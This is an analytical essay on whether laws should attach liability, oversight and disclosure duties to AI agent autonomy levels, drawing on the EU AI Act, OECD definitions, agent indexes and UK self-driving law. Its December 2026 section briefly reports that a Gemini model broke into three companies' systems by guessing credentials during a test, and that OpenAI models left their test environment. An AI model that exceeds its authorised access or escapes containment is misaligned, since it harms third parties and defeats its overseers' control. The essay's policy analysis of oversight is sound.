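# Whether regulators should tie AI agent obligations to autonomy levels

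## What do the OECD definition and the EU AI Act say about autonomy?

An AI agent is an AI system that plans and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, usually with software tools such as a web browser, a code editor or a payment account. Agents differ in how much they do before a person steps in. One drafts an email and waits, while another works overnight and reports in the morning. Autonomy is the degree to which a system acts without human involvement. It differs from capability, which is how well the system performs. A very capable agent has little autonomy if its developer makes it ask before every step.

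Some policy analysts want legal duties to depend on autonomy. Three kinds of duty are at issue. Liability rules determine who pays when an agent causes harm. Oversight duties require a company to let people monitor, approve, stop or correct what a system does. Disclosure duties require it to document or report the system's properties, tests or incidents. Any of these can fall on the developer (the EU's "provider"), who builds the model or the agent, or on the deployer, the organisation that uses the agent in its own activities. The user, who gives the agent its task, may be someone else.

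Debates about agents often conflate three ways a law can use autonomy. Autonomy can be part of the definition of what the law covers, or a factor that a regulator or company has to weigh along with other facts. It can also be a trigger, where the law sets out numbered levels and attaches duties to each, so that moving an agent from level 3 to level 4 brings new obligations. The OECD (Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development), an intergovernmental body whose definition of AI many governments have borrowed, mentions autonomy only in that definition. The EU AI Act, the Union's 2024 regulation on artificial intelligence, uses autonomy in its definition and as a factor in a few decisions. Neither text contains numbered levels or duties that depend on them.

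### One travel booker at five levels

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) provides the kind of scale that a trigger would need. It defines autonomy as the extent to which developers design an agent to operate without user involvement, and it names five levels after the user's remaining role. The model, tools and surroundings stay fixed across the levels, and only the design changes. The paper's running example is a research report on the economics of generative AI, but a travel-booking agent can also illustrate the levels. In this example, the agent has a browser, a calendar and a payment card at every level, and the user always asks for a long weekend in Lisbon.

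At L1 the user is an operator. The traveller plans the trip and visits the airline sites, while the agent suggests search terms, summarises fare rules on request and fills in a form only when told to. It does not choose between a cheap flight with an overnight layover and an expensive direct one, because L1 agents do not make decisions that depend on preference. At L2 the user is a collaborator. The agent drafts an itinerary and the traveller edits it, then the agent handles flights while the traveller handles hotels. Both see the same record of progress, and the traveller can take over the browser at any time.

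At L3, the traveller is a consultant. The agent does most of the planning and booking but asks for what only the traveller knows, such as whether a 6 a.m. departure is worth the saving. The traveller can pause the agent and request changes but may no longer be able to take over. At L4, the traveller is an approver. The agent makes all the choices and interrupts only when it is stuck or about to do something consequential, such as pay. The traveller can set in advance which actions need approval. At L5, the traveller is an observer, and the agent books the trip without consulting them. They can read an activity log, but can intervene only by using an emergency off switch.

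Based on public releases and demos as of June 2025, Feng and colleagues put Microsoft Copilot at L1, OpenAI's Operator at L2, Google's Gemini Deep Research at L3 and the coding agent Devin at L4. Their L5 examples were research systems.

The level is a design choice, so a developer can move an agent from L4 to L3 by adding a consultation step, without changing the model. The same essay proposes certificates that would cap the level at which an agent may run. The level also has little to do with permissions, meaning which tools, data and accounts the agent may use. An agent that can only call a calculator may still run all day unsupervised. The "user" on this scale can also be another AI agent. If a company's scheduling agent orders the Lisbon trip and approves the payment, the travel booker is at L4 even though no person has reviewed anything. Lawmakers who care about human involvement would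 have to change who counts as a user before they used the scale.

### The OECD's two wordings

The OECD adopted its definition of an AI system in 2019 and revised it in 2023. The EU then used most of the revised text, but not the revised sentence on autonomy.

| | OECD, 2019 | OECD, 2023 | EU AI Act, Article 3(1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | "AI systems are designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | "Different AI systems vary in their levels of autonomy and adaptiveness after deployment" | "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" |
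| Adaptiveness | absent | in the same sentence | "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" |
| Objectives | human-defined | explicit or implicit | explicit or implicit |
| Outputs | predictions, recommendations, decisions | the same, plus content | as in the OECD's 2023 text |

The OECD changed the sentence to make clear that it compares different systems, because "varying levels" could suggest a single system whose level shifts over time. The EU kept the older phrase, even after the July 2026 amendments known as the Digital Omnibus, as the marked-up text in the law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. For agents, the reading that the OECD wanted to rule out is plausible, because the same travel booker can run at L2 on Monday and at L4 on Tuesday if its user changes a setting. But such a shift makes no difference under the Act,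 because the definition attaches no consequence to a higher level and treats an L1 copilot and an L5 agent equally as AI systems.

The OECD's *What is AI*, summarising an explanatory memorandum, defines autonomy as "the degree to which a system can learn or act without human involvement", once humans have delegated autonomy to it and automated the process. This is broader than the definition that Feng and colleagues use, because it includes learning as well as acting. The OECD also notes that human supervision can come at any stage of a system's life, from design and data collection to verification and operation, so engineers who spent months testing the travel booker have supervised it in some sense even if nobody watches it book. Feng and colleagues look only at the user's role while the agent works, so the two approaches could rank the same pair of agents in opposite orders.

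The OECD definition "intentionally does not address the issue of liability and responsibility", which the OECD says ultimately rests with humans. It leaves each jurisdiction free to regulate as it likes, and the OECD adds that lawmakers may need further criteria to tailor the definition to a specific context. The definition therefore supports neither side in the argument over whether liability should follow autonomy.

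The OECD came closer to a scale of autonomy in February 2026 with *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations* (2026), a working paper that compares existing definitions of AI agents and of "agentic AI". The latter generally means several coordinated agents that pursue a complex goal over a longer period. According to PPC Land's *OECD maps what agentic AI actually is*, a trade-press account, most of the 18 definitions share three features: autonomy, objectives and outputs. The paper separates autonomy from agency, which it defines as the capacity to form goals, reason over the long term and adapt strategy, so a thermostat can have autonomy without agency.

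The paper also describes four levels of "action autonomy". With none, the system recommends and a human decides whether to act. With low action autonomy it acts only after a human approves, with medium it acts unless a human stops it, and with high it acts without human involvement. The OECD attaches no duties to these levels, and they don't correspond to L1 to L5. An L4 travel booker that buys train tickets freely but asks before it buys a flight has low action autonomy for flights and medium or high for trains. An L5 agent comes with an off switch, which arguably makes it medium on the OECD's scale, although L5 is the highest level on the other. The OECD seems to regard its categories as a start. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an OECD post about the paper, suggests that later typologies could sort systems by level of autonomy, adaptiveness, domain and scale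 of impact.

### Use and capability come first in the EU AI Act

The Act's heaviest duties on AI systems depend on what a system is for. Its Annex III lists uses in eight areas, among them employment, education, essential services such as credit and public benefits, law enforcement and border control. If a provider intends a system for one of those uses, the system is "high-risk". (Safety components of regulated products, such as medical devices, get there by a separate route.)

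Autonomy plays almost no part at this stage. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) calls intended purpose "the only relevant determinant" and says human involvement "has no effect on the classification". The travel booker is not high-risk even at L5, because booking holidays is not on the list. The Commission's *AI Act* page gives CV-sorting software for recruitment as an example of a high-risk use, and such software remains high-risk even if a recruiter reads every file.

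Under a narrow exception in Article 6(3), a provider can exempt a system that falls under a listed use but poses no significant risk, for example because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares work that a person then does. The degree of human involvement can help to show that the risk is not significant, but adding a requirement for human sign-off is not enough to earn the exemption. A system that profiles people never qualifies. Under the guidelines, providers should also assess an agentic system made of linked parts as a whole if the parts together serve a high-risk purpose, so a company cannot avoid the high-risk rules by splitting one agent into several that each look harmless. The guidelines are still a draft, and the European Commission notes that they are not binding and that only the Court of Justice can interpret the Act with authority.

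The EU AI Act places additional duties on providers of general-purpose models, the large models on which most agents run, if those models are capable enough to pose systemic risk. Under *Article 51*, a model with "high impact capabilities" falls into this category. The law presumes a model has such capabilities if its training used more than 10^25 floating-point operations, according to a summary by the accounting firm EY (2025).

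### Where autonomy counts as a factor

Autonomy matters most directly after a system has become high-risk. Article 14(3), in the consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires oversight measures "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider can build these measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to put in place. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge of oversight must be able to:

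- understand the system's limits, monitor it and interpret its output
- stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on what a machine produces
- disregard, override or reverse an output
- intervene, or halt the system with a stop button or something similar

An agent that screens job applicants might need only modest extra measures if it consults a recruiter before each shortlist, as an L3 design would. An L5 version would need considerably more, since an off switch covers only the last item. The employer's procedures would determine whether anyone could reverse a rejection the agent had already sent. The Act leaves open how much more oversight each step up in autonomy calls for. The provider makes that judgement first, and an authority may later disagree.

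Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to the high-risk list within the eight areas. The text on artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 7* page gives eleven criteria that the Commission must take into account. One is how far a system acts autonomously and whether a human can override a harmful decision. Others include the extent of possible harm, how dependent people are on the outcome and whether anyone can easily reverse it. The classification applies to a kind of use, not a particular product. If the Commission added a new employment use because agents were performing it with little human control, every system intended for that use would become high-risk, including those that ask a person at each step.

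Within the EU AI Act, autonomy could matter most in Annex XIII. The annex lists seven criteria for designating a model as one with systemic risk, which the Commission can do even if the model's training compute is below the threshold. One criterion covers benchmarks and evaluations of the model's capabilities, including "its level of autonomy and scalability" and the tools it can use. The Commission writes in its FAQ that autonomy or tool use "can be decisive". However, this criterion concerns the autonomy of the model being evaluated, not how a company has set up an agent that runs on it. Two travel-booking agents built on the same model, one at L1 and one at L5, are therefore treated the same, and the duties fall on the model's provider. Feng and colleagues would probably describe most of what this criterion covers as capability.

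The July 2026 amendments added the words "Agentic AI" to the Act. The words appear in the new Annex XIV, in a code that outside assessment bodies use when they apply for permission to certify systems. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text shows that the entry creates no duty for anyone who builds or runs an agent.

### What binds agents in December 2026

Article 14, the only provision under which a system's own autonomy changes the duties attached to it, does not apply yet. According to the law firm Arthur Cox, the amendments postponed the high-risk duties for Annex III uses from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The duties for regulated products start on 2 August 2028.

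Other parts of the Act already apply to agents. The European Commission, which describes its thinking on agents as preliminary, does not treat them as a separate category and considers the definitions of an AI system and a general-purpose model sufficient to cover them. Eight prohibitions have applied since February 2025, and the Commission highlights the bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting people's vulnerabilities as relevant to agent design. A ninth, on systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child abuse material, takes effect in December 2026. On the Commission's timetable, transparency duties started in August 2026, so providers must make sure people know when they are dealing with a machine. Providers of general-purpose models have had duties since August 2025, and those whose models carry systemic risk must also assess and reduce that risk, including by examining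 the models' autonomous capabilities and use in agents. A person who uses the travel booker for a private holiday has no deployer's duties.

Whether this is enough became a public dispute in September 2026, after Google disclosed that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test. The model had found information online and guessed credentials that it treated as within the test's scope. Anthropic and OpenAI had reported similar incidents. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson answered calls for new safeguards by saying that the EU already has "everything in place". The Commission argues that duties on advanced models, including the duty to deal with a possible loss of control, apply from the start of the main training run until the model is retired. Since August, its AI Office has also been able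 to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model.

Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, agrees that the powers exist but thinks the AI Office lacks the political backing, staff and expertise to use them. The evidence so far lends his concern some support. The Commission has admitted that OpenAI failed to file a required report on an incident in May, when OpenAI's models left their test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a software service. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, said the Commission's information requests to providers were necessary but not enough to enforce the Act.

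Gianmarco Gori, a legal scholar at Vrije Universiteit Brussel, has a more basic doubt because the Act is product legislation, built on ideas such as "placing on the market". He sees no consensus on how the AI Office's powers apply to a model still in testing. Article 2(8) exempts research and testing before a product reaches the market, but not "testing in real world conditions", and a laboratory test that extends to the open internet fits neither description well. The Commission's reading seems the better one for a model whose earlier versions are already on sale, but it is much less secure for a model with no released versions.

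*Mind the Gap* (2026), a survey of eleven regulatory instruments including the Act and the OECD's recommendation on AI, argues more broadly that such frameworks create safe harbours for the design decisions that determine whether an agent causes harm. Still, none of the experts in Soares's article asked for duties tied to autonomy levels. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, pointed out that a provider can respond to a market restriction by shutting down one model and switching to another, and suggested that regulators spell out which safeguards they could demand. Pandit's example was cutting a model's internet access until its provider fixed the safety problem, which is a limit on permissions.

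## How autonomous are deployed agents, and can their level be measured?

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed public attempt to grade the agents now on sale. It records 45 fields of information about each of 30 agents as of 31 December 2025, from where the developer is incorporated to whether users can stop the agent. One field is an autonomy level from L1 to L5. Kevin Feng, the first author of that scale, also co-wrote the Index.

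This Index is easy to confuse with an earlier AI Agent Index, which Stephen Casper and others published in February 2025. The earlier one covered 67 agents, and only 13 of their developers gave information about safety policies, according to Iyer (2025), in *Researchers Develop an AI Agent Index to Inform Governance of Agentic Systems*. The number 13 also appears in the newer Index's best-known finding, but there it counts highly autonomous agents.

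### How the Index chose and graded its agents

Staufer and colleagues selected 30 agents from 95 candidates. Each agent had to have at least intermediate autonomy, pursue a broad goal by making three or more tool calls on its own, have write access to a computer and handle new kinds of task. It also needed some sign of impact, such as 10,000 web searches or a developer worth $1 billion, and had to be a public, general-purpose product that works without programming skill. The selection comprised 12 chat agents, 5 browser agents and 13 enterprise platforms, which companies use to build agents for their own work. These criteria exclude specialist agents, such as those for legal analysis, and anything a company runs only internally.

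The annotators used public documents, websites and demos, and ran no experiments on the agents. In December 2025 they sent each company its draft entries and allowed four weeks for corrections. Only 23% replied, and only 4 of 30 sent substantive comments. (The earlier Index had a 36% response rate, which Staufer and colleagues attribute to the academic groups it included.) Developers have therefore neither confirmed nor disputed most of the levels, which rest on outsiders' reading of help pages and marketing.

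The Index uses one scale to admit agents and another to grade them. To be included, an agent must have what Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel call "intermediate autonomy", which means it does most tasks independently but relies on a person for critical decisions. Staufer and colleagues treat this as equivalent to L2 on Feng's scale, then grade every agent from L1 to L5 on that scale. The match is loose, because the description sounds closer to L3 than to L2. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey that compares several scales, shows that intermediate autonomy is level 3 of 5 on its original scale. The survey also includes a scale by Meredith Ringel Morris and others on which the AI is a "consultant" at level 2 and a "collaborator" at level 3, whereas Feng's scale describes the user's role and has the user as a collaborator at L2 and a consultant at L3. Regulators who refer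 to "level 3" in a law would therefore have to specify which scale they mean.

### What the Index found

Chat agents generally operate at L1 to L3, because they carry out one set of actions and then wait for the next message. Browser agents operate at L4 to L5. Enterprise agents operate at L1 to L2 while a customer is designing them and at L3 to L5 once deployed. After deployment, a new email or database change can start them without anyone being involved.

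Some agents fall outside these ranges. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, counts as a chat agent but reaches L4, while OpenAI's Atlas browser is at L2 to L4. Staufer and colleagues cite Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use as examples of browser agents that give users little chance to intervene, but the AI Agent Index website lists Browser Use as an enterprise agent. The sample includes only five browser agents, so a regulator shouldn't assume that all browser agents are L4 to L5.

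According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details* page, only four of the 13 agents with "frontier levels of autonomy" have any disclosed agentic safety evaluation, meaning a test of the agent itself and not just of the underlying model. The page also reports that 25 of the 30 agents have no disclosed internal safety results.

Developers disclose no agentic evaluation for nine of the 13 highly autonomous agents (69%), and publish no internal results for 25 of all 30 agents (83%). These figures don't show that the most autonomous agents are more transparent, because they cover different groups of agents and count different documents. The first counts highly autonomous agents with no published safety evaluation of their own, and the second counts agents whose developers have released no results from internal safety testing. A developer could describe an evaluation of its agent without releasing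 the results.

The count of four out of 13 is also less certain than it looks. The Index doesn't define "frontier levels", so outsiders can't check which agents belong to the 13. One of the four, Gemini 2.5 Computer Use, does not appear under that name in the list of 30. The Index's evidence for Claude Code is a section on agentic misuse in the safety document for Opus 4.5, which is a model rather than an agent. A stricter annotator might have counted fewer than four.

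Even so, the disclosure gap is hard to dismiss. Of 240 safety-related entries (eight fields for each agent), 135 contain no public information. The share of entries without public information is 66% for enterprise agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat agents. An earlier count in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds* put the share slightly higher for browser agents than for enterprise agents, so the order of those two is unreliable.

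The Index gives regulators good evidence that developers publish little about the safety of agents, including those that run with the least supervision. It can't show whether autonomy predicts harm, because nobody tested the agents or measured how often they caused damage, and the entry requirement excluded the low-autonomy systems needed for comparison. The Index lists known incidents or security concerns for eight agents: two of the five browser agents, three of the 12 chat agents and three of the 13 enterprise agents. These numbers are too small to support a trend, and security researchers probably examine popular products most closely.

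Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting seems insufficient and that policymakers may need structured requirements. They want evaluations to cover the agent with its tools in use, and they ask developers for safety documents specific to each agent. They do not propose tying any of this to an agent's autonomy level.

### One product at several levels

Giving each product a single grade is a problem because the autonomy level on enterprise platforms differs between design and deployment. Other products in the Index change level with a mode or a setting.

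| Product | At its lower level | At its higher level |
|---|---|---|
| HubSpot Breeze | L1 to L3 while a customer designs an agent | L5 when events trigger the agent automatically |
| Salesforce Agentforce | L1 in the design tool | L3 for the resulting agent |
| Perplexity | L2 in ordinary use | L5 in Deep Research |
| Claude Code | L1 in plan mode | L4 with auto-approve on |

HubSpot's platform requires approval of actions by default, but customers can let agents that start automatically run in the background without it. HubSpot can't foresee every use of its platform, and customers can't inspect the model, so neither has all the facts that a regulator would want an autonomy grade to be based on.

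Users also change an agent's autonomy level as they get used to the product. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) is the best evidence on this. It uses data from interactive Claude Code sessions, which Anthropic can follow from start to finish, and a random sample of 998,481 tool calls that customers' agents made through its public API, which other companies use to build on its models. Claude classified much of the data because privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from reading the records themselves.

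Claude Code asks for approval of each action by default. People with fewer than 50 sessions switched to full auto-approve in roughly 20% of sessions, which rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. Users also interrupted Claude more often as they gained experience, from 5% of turns (the stretches of work between Claude starting and stopping) among those with about 10 sessions to around 9% among more experienced users. Anthropic's explanation is that beginners check each step in advance, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

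That is plausible, but the data allow other readings. Someone who reaches 750 sessions within a few months differs from a typical beginner in more than practice, and experienced users may take on harder tasks that need more correction. A higher interruption rate also does not prove that users caught the mistakes that mattered. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), but in 17% of cases they did so because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

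Auto-approve raises Claude Code to L4 on the Index's grading, so the share of sessions at that level roughly doubles as users gain experience, even if the developer changes nothing. It is unclear how to grade a session in which the user turns approvals off but watches closely and interrupts twice. Claude Code also stops on its own initiative to ask for clarification, and it did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. Anthropic concludes that autonomy is "not a fixed property of a model or system" and that the model, the user and the product shape it together.

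The API sample offers rough evidence that high autonomy is a poor proxy for high risk. Claude scored each action from 1 to 10 on both, and Anthropic averaged the scores over groups of similar actions. Automated cryptocurrency trading scored 7.7 for autonomy and only 2.2 for risk, while retrieving patients' medical records scored 3.2 for autonomy and 4.4 for risk. Actions that hid code for stealing access keys inside ordinary software features had the highest risk score among Anthropic's published examples and also scored 8.0 for autonomy, but Anthropic suspects that many of them were security tests. The scores are a model's estimates of what could go wrong, and they don't show how often high autonomy or high risk leads to harm. Anthropic also can't tell whether the trades were real.

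Anthropic advises policymakers not to mandate particular forms of oversight, such as human approval of every action, and to focus instead on whether people can monitor agents and intervene. Anthropic sells the product that such rules would cover, and requiring approvals would make it slower to use. Its data come only from its own models, and nearly half of the API calls were for software engineering, where people can easily test the results, so the advice may apply less well to an agent that handles insurance claims.

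### Reading autonomy from code

A regulator could try to avoid the variation between users by looking at how a developer built the agent. Cihon, Stein and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI agent autonomy*, tested this on ten applications that use AutoGen, an open-source framework for building agents. Without running the applications, three raters read the code that connects the model to its tools and scored five attributes as lower, middle or higher autonomy. Two attributes concern impact (what actions the system can take and in what environment), and three concern oversight (how the agents' interactions are organised, when they consult a person and what a person can see).

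Some of the scoring is mechanical. AutoGen has a setting for human input with the values "always", "terminate" and "never", and an agent set to "never" gets the highest score for that attribute. Seven of the ten applications got that score. But even "always" doesn't guarantee human input, because a developer can add an automatic reply that lets the agent continue after a delay.

The three raters, all trained researchers, agreed reasonably well overall on the ten programs, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.64. Kappa is the agreement beyond chance as a share of the maximum possible, so 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than guessing. It was 0.65 for human involvement but only 0.30 for actions, partly because developers add their own tools or other frameworks that are hard to trace. With this much disagreement among trained researchers, a company would have ample grounds to dispute its grade.

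Combining the attributes into one level would also be difficult. GPT-Academic, one of the ten applications, always consults a person, yet it scored in the highest band for actions, environment and organisation. It could be rated low-autonomy or high-autonomy, depending on whether permissions count. Code inspection also misses how an agent behaves when it runs and how users respond to it. Of the 30 products in the 2025 Index, 23 are fully closed-source, so a regulator would need legal access to their code before inspecting it.

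Capability tests are easier to get and may be used instead. Lassiter and Bent write that most evaluations of autonomy rely on capability benchmarks, though they give an example rather than a count. A better model scores higher on such tests even if the agent asks for approval as often as before. The results can also be far from practice. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a person nearly five hours. Yet the median Claude Code turn lasted about 45 seconds, and the 99.9th percentile was about 42 minutes. METR's figure measures task difficulty and the Claude Code figures measure elapsed time, so the gap between them does not itself measure unused autonomy. Neither measure can be converted into a level from L1 to L5.

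### Grading a product, a configuration or a session

Before assigning levels, a regulator would have to decide what to grade. A single grade for the whole product is simple to publish, but the regulator must base it on either the default setting or the highest one available. Grading Claude Code by its default setting would understate its autonomy in the 40% or more of experienced users' sessions that run on full auto-approve. Grading it by its highest setting would put it at L4 even for beginners, most of whom approve actions as they go.

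Grading a configuration (a particular combination of tools, triggers and approval rules) seems more workable for duties that apply before anyone uses the agent. An inspector can check a configuration in advance. HubSpot Breeze with approvals on would get a different grade from the same platform with automatic triggers. But the customer often chooses the configuration, so the grade would have to change whenever the customer changed it. Defaults would still matter a good deal, since Cihon and colleagues found that developers kept most of AutoGen's default settings.

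Grading the autonomy of each session would be the most accurate approach, but the grade would come too late for duties that must apply before the session starts. It could help establish what happened in an accident if someone had kept a record. Only 10 of the 30 agents in the Index offer detailed traces of their actions. Anthropic cannot reliably link separate API requests into one session, so the records for agents built on its models would have to come from the companies that run them.

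## Should liability shift to developers as agents become more autonomous?

*An Autonomy-Based Classification* (2025) argues that liability should shift to developers as agents become more autonomous. The European think tank Interface published this policy brief with the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body. The brief deals with tort law, which lets people claim compensation for harm even from someone they have no contract with. Most of its argument concerns negligence, where the claimant must show that the defendant fell below the standard of care, meaning the care the law expects of a reasonable person in the defendant's position, and that this caused a foreseeable harm. Strict liability is harsher, because the defendant must pay even after taking every reasonable precaution. The law usually reserves it for dangerous activities, such as running a chemical plant.

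Interface holds that liability should fall on whoever can best control how an agent operates. As an agent becomes more autonomous, its user makes fewer decisions and has fewer chances to correct a bad one, while the developers have already settled how it plans, when it asks the user and what makes it stop. Courts should therefore expect less of the user and more of the developers. With the most autonomous agents, some danger may remain however careful everyone is, and Interface suggests that strict liability may be appropriate in that case.

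The brief sorts agents into five levels, from simple (level 1) to fully autonomous (level 5). Feng and colleagues' L1 to L5 depend only on the user's role, but Interface also counts how general the agent's tasks are and which tools and environments it can reach. An agent could therefore move up a level because its developer gave it access to the open web, even if its user still approves every click. That makes sense for strict liability, which depends on danger, but it fits badly with the argument from control, because the user has lost no control.

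| Interface's level | Who is responsible, in the summary | Who is responsible, in the main text | Strict liability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2: narrow tasks, substantial oversight | largely the user | the user, who is "in charge" | unlikely |
| 3: more advanced decisions | shift to developers begins | still the user | unlikely |
| 4: broad goals, perhaps with built-in checks | shift continues | moves away from the user | depends on the checks |
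| 5: open-ended access, little oversight | developers bear more | moves away from the user | possible |

The brief's summary and main text are inconsistent about level 3. In the summary, responsibility starts to shift at levels 3 and 4, but in the main text users stay "in charge" through level 3. A court could therefore cite the brief for either side in a level 3 case.

Interface also expects the scheme to change what developers build. If level 5 agents carried a higher standard of care, developers might prefer level 3 or 4 agents with explicit control points, such as user approval of payments. That is plausible, but adding an approval prompt is also the easiest way to lower an agent's level. A developer could ship the agent with approvals on, let users switch them off (as experienced Claude Code users often do) and then argue that those users had accepted the risk. Interface also notes that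 some scholars expect stricter liability to deter smaller firms, but that the evidence is inconclusive.

### What UK law on self-driving vehicles does

The brief's main precedent is a pair of British statutes, a 2018 insurance law and the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*. Interface describes both as using a classification based on levels of autonomy, with liability moving away from the occupant above a threshold. The car industry does have such scales, but the 2024 Act works differently. It came out of a four-year review by the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission, according to Slaughter and May's *The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 becomes law in the UK*.

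It has one self-driving test, which a vehicle passes if its maker intends a feature to let it travel autonomously and it can do so safely and legally. "Autonomously" means that equipment controls the vehicle and nobody is monitoring it or its surroundings in order to intervene immediately. The result can vary with place and circumstances, so the same car might pass on a motorway and fail in a city centre.

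Once a vehicle passes the test, it still needs authorisation from the Secretary of State. Each authorisation must name a company, the "authorised self-driving entity", with general responsibility for ensuring that the vehicle continues to meet the test. This company must be of good repute, financially sound and competent. The authorisation also specifies whether each feature has a "user-in-charge" or no user in charge. Shakespeare Martineau's *Automated Vehicles Act 2024 one year on* explains that a user-in-charge feature can drive the vehicle for only part of a journey, so somebody has to be there for the rest. These two modes apply only to vehicles that have already passed the test, and both come with conditions unrelated to autonomy, although they could be called a short scale of autonomy.

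Interface also misreads the phrase "in charge". Early in the brief, it correctly reports that the user-in-charge is not criminally liable for how the vehicle drives itself. Later it writes that users are liable when they are "in charge" of the vehicle, and derives from this its rule that users should answer for agents at levels 1 to 3. But under section 47 of the *Automated Vehicles Act 2024*, a user-in-charge commits no offence arising from the way the vehicle drives while the feature is on. Interface seems to have an ordinary driver in mind. Holding users responsible for agents at levels 1 to 3 may still be sensible, but the Act's treatment of the user-in-charge is not a precedent for it.

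The limits on this protection are more useful for agents than the levels would be. The vehicle can demand that the user take over, and the user's immunity ends after a transition period. That period must be long enough for the user to prepare and take control, and the vehicle must keep driving safely in the meantime. By that standard, an agent that asks for approval at 3 a.m. and goes ahead after ten seconds has not handed control to the user. Immunity also doesn't cover a user who tampers with the equipment to switch on the feature where the authorisation doesn't allow it.

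These sections also do not make the company guilty of the offence that the user escapes. If the vehicle breaks a traffic rule, the Secretary of State has grounds to change, suspend or withdraw its authorisation. Compensation is handled separately and, as Interface describes it, insurers pay the victim promptly and then recover the money from whoever was best placed to prevent the harm. This is a good way to compensate victims, but the only autonomy distinction it needs is whether the vehicle was driving itself.

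So the Act supports the principle that a person who isn't driving shouldn't be held responsible for the driving, but only after the state has checked the vehicle against a safety standard. Ministers must set that standard so that authorised vehicles are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Interface acknowledges that AI agents have no comparable authorisation regime, and concludes that users must take more care in choosing an agent and that developers must give clearer information about what it can do and how safe it is.

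This concession weakens the argument more than Interface acknowledges. Under the Act, authorisation releases the user from liability. Someone who sends out a vehicle with nobody in a position to control it commits an offence unless it has an authorised feature and a licensed operator. The maximum sentence is two years in prison, or life if the vehicle kills somebody. An unapproved agent running at L5 looks more like an unauthorised vehicle than an authorised one, so the analogy would increase the user's responsibility.

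Interface pointed out in April 2025 that Britain's liability rules for self-driving vehicles were also untested, because the vehicles were not yet in use on the roads there. It accepted that vehicles threaten life more directly than most AI agents do and operate in a more limited domain.

### Users who choose the most autonomous agent

If less control always meant less liability, users could shed liability by choosing an agent that never consults them. This is moral hazard, in which people take more risks because somebody else bears the cost. Suppose a small business owner can buy one agent that asks before it pays suppliers and another that doesn't. The second saves time, and under a crude version of Interface's rule, its developer would also pay for any damage.

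Interface raises this objection itself and replies that neither side should be "fully off the hook". Users should still take care in choosing and overseeing an agent. Developers should provide reasonable opportunities for oversight, share what they know about the agent's performance and add safeguards for when human oversight fails.

The reply is good, but it changes the proposal. Much of the user's duty now moves earlier, to when the user picks the agent, gives it permissions and sets its limits, rather than shrinking steadily as autonomy rises. To judge that choice, a court needs to know what the user let the agent do. For example, it is reasonable to let an L5 agent sort holiday photographs, but probably not to give the same agent access to the company's bank account without a spending limit.

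Under the vehicle Act, a user-inharge commits an offence if, when the feature was switched on, it would have been obvious to a competent and careful user that the vehicle was in a dangerous state. The same test would suit agents. A user would share the liability if they started an agent despite a plain warning, but not if they had no way of seeing the defect.

Under strict liability, the developer pays for harm even if it wasn't careless, so the user has little financial reason to be careful unless the user's own fault reduces the award. The risk of user carelessness is greatest when the agent harms a third party, because a user who could lose their own money, and isn't sure of getting it back, already has a reason to pay attention.

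### Autonomy is no excuse

The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, has so far not accepted autonomy as a reason to reduce anyone's responsibility. *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents* (Stan, 2026) reports an ICO statement of 8 October in which Richard Nevinson, its director of technology regulation, said that the autonomy of agents is "not an excuse for poor compliance". The ICO had been asking OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the UK's AI Security Institute about tests and deployments, after reports that agents had bypassed protections and reached external systems.

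On 30 October, the ICO and the regulators for competition, financial services and communications published a joint statement through their shared body, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). DRCF's *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (2026) describes the statement as an account of how existing legal frameworks apply to personal AI agents. On 16 November, the four regulators followed the statement with a DRCF letter to ministers setting out what they expect of firms bringing such agents to market.

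These regulators' foresight paper, DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (March 2026), sets out a five-level autonomy spectrum but, as the law firm Ashurst notes, also maintains that autonomy does not reduce accountability. Research by the competition regulator, described in Lewis Silkin's *The DRCF's quiet warning to businesses on agentic AI* (2026), goes further and associates greater autonomy with greater responsibility. The research accompanied guidance for businesses that deploy agents, which suggests that the added responsibility falls on them, contrary to Interface's proposal.

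According to the DRCF's summary of its sessions with industry, some firms wanted duties to follow an autonomy spectrum, adjusted for context, and liability to come in tiers with a clear "issuer of record". Those firms would be among the companies subject to the tiers.

California has a similar rule to the ICO's in its civil law. Under AB 316, in force since 1 January 2026, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm can't argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The statute's definition of AI includes autonomy, as the OECD's does, but AB 316 doesn't set autonomy levels, and the rule applies however autonomous the agent is.

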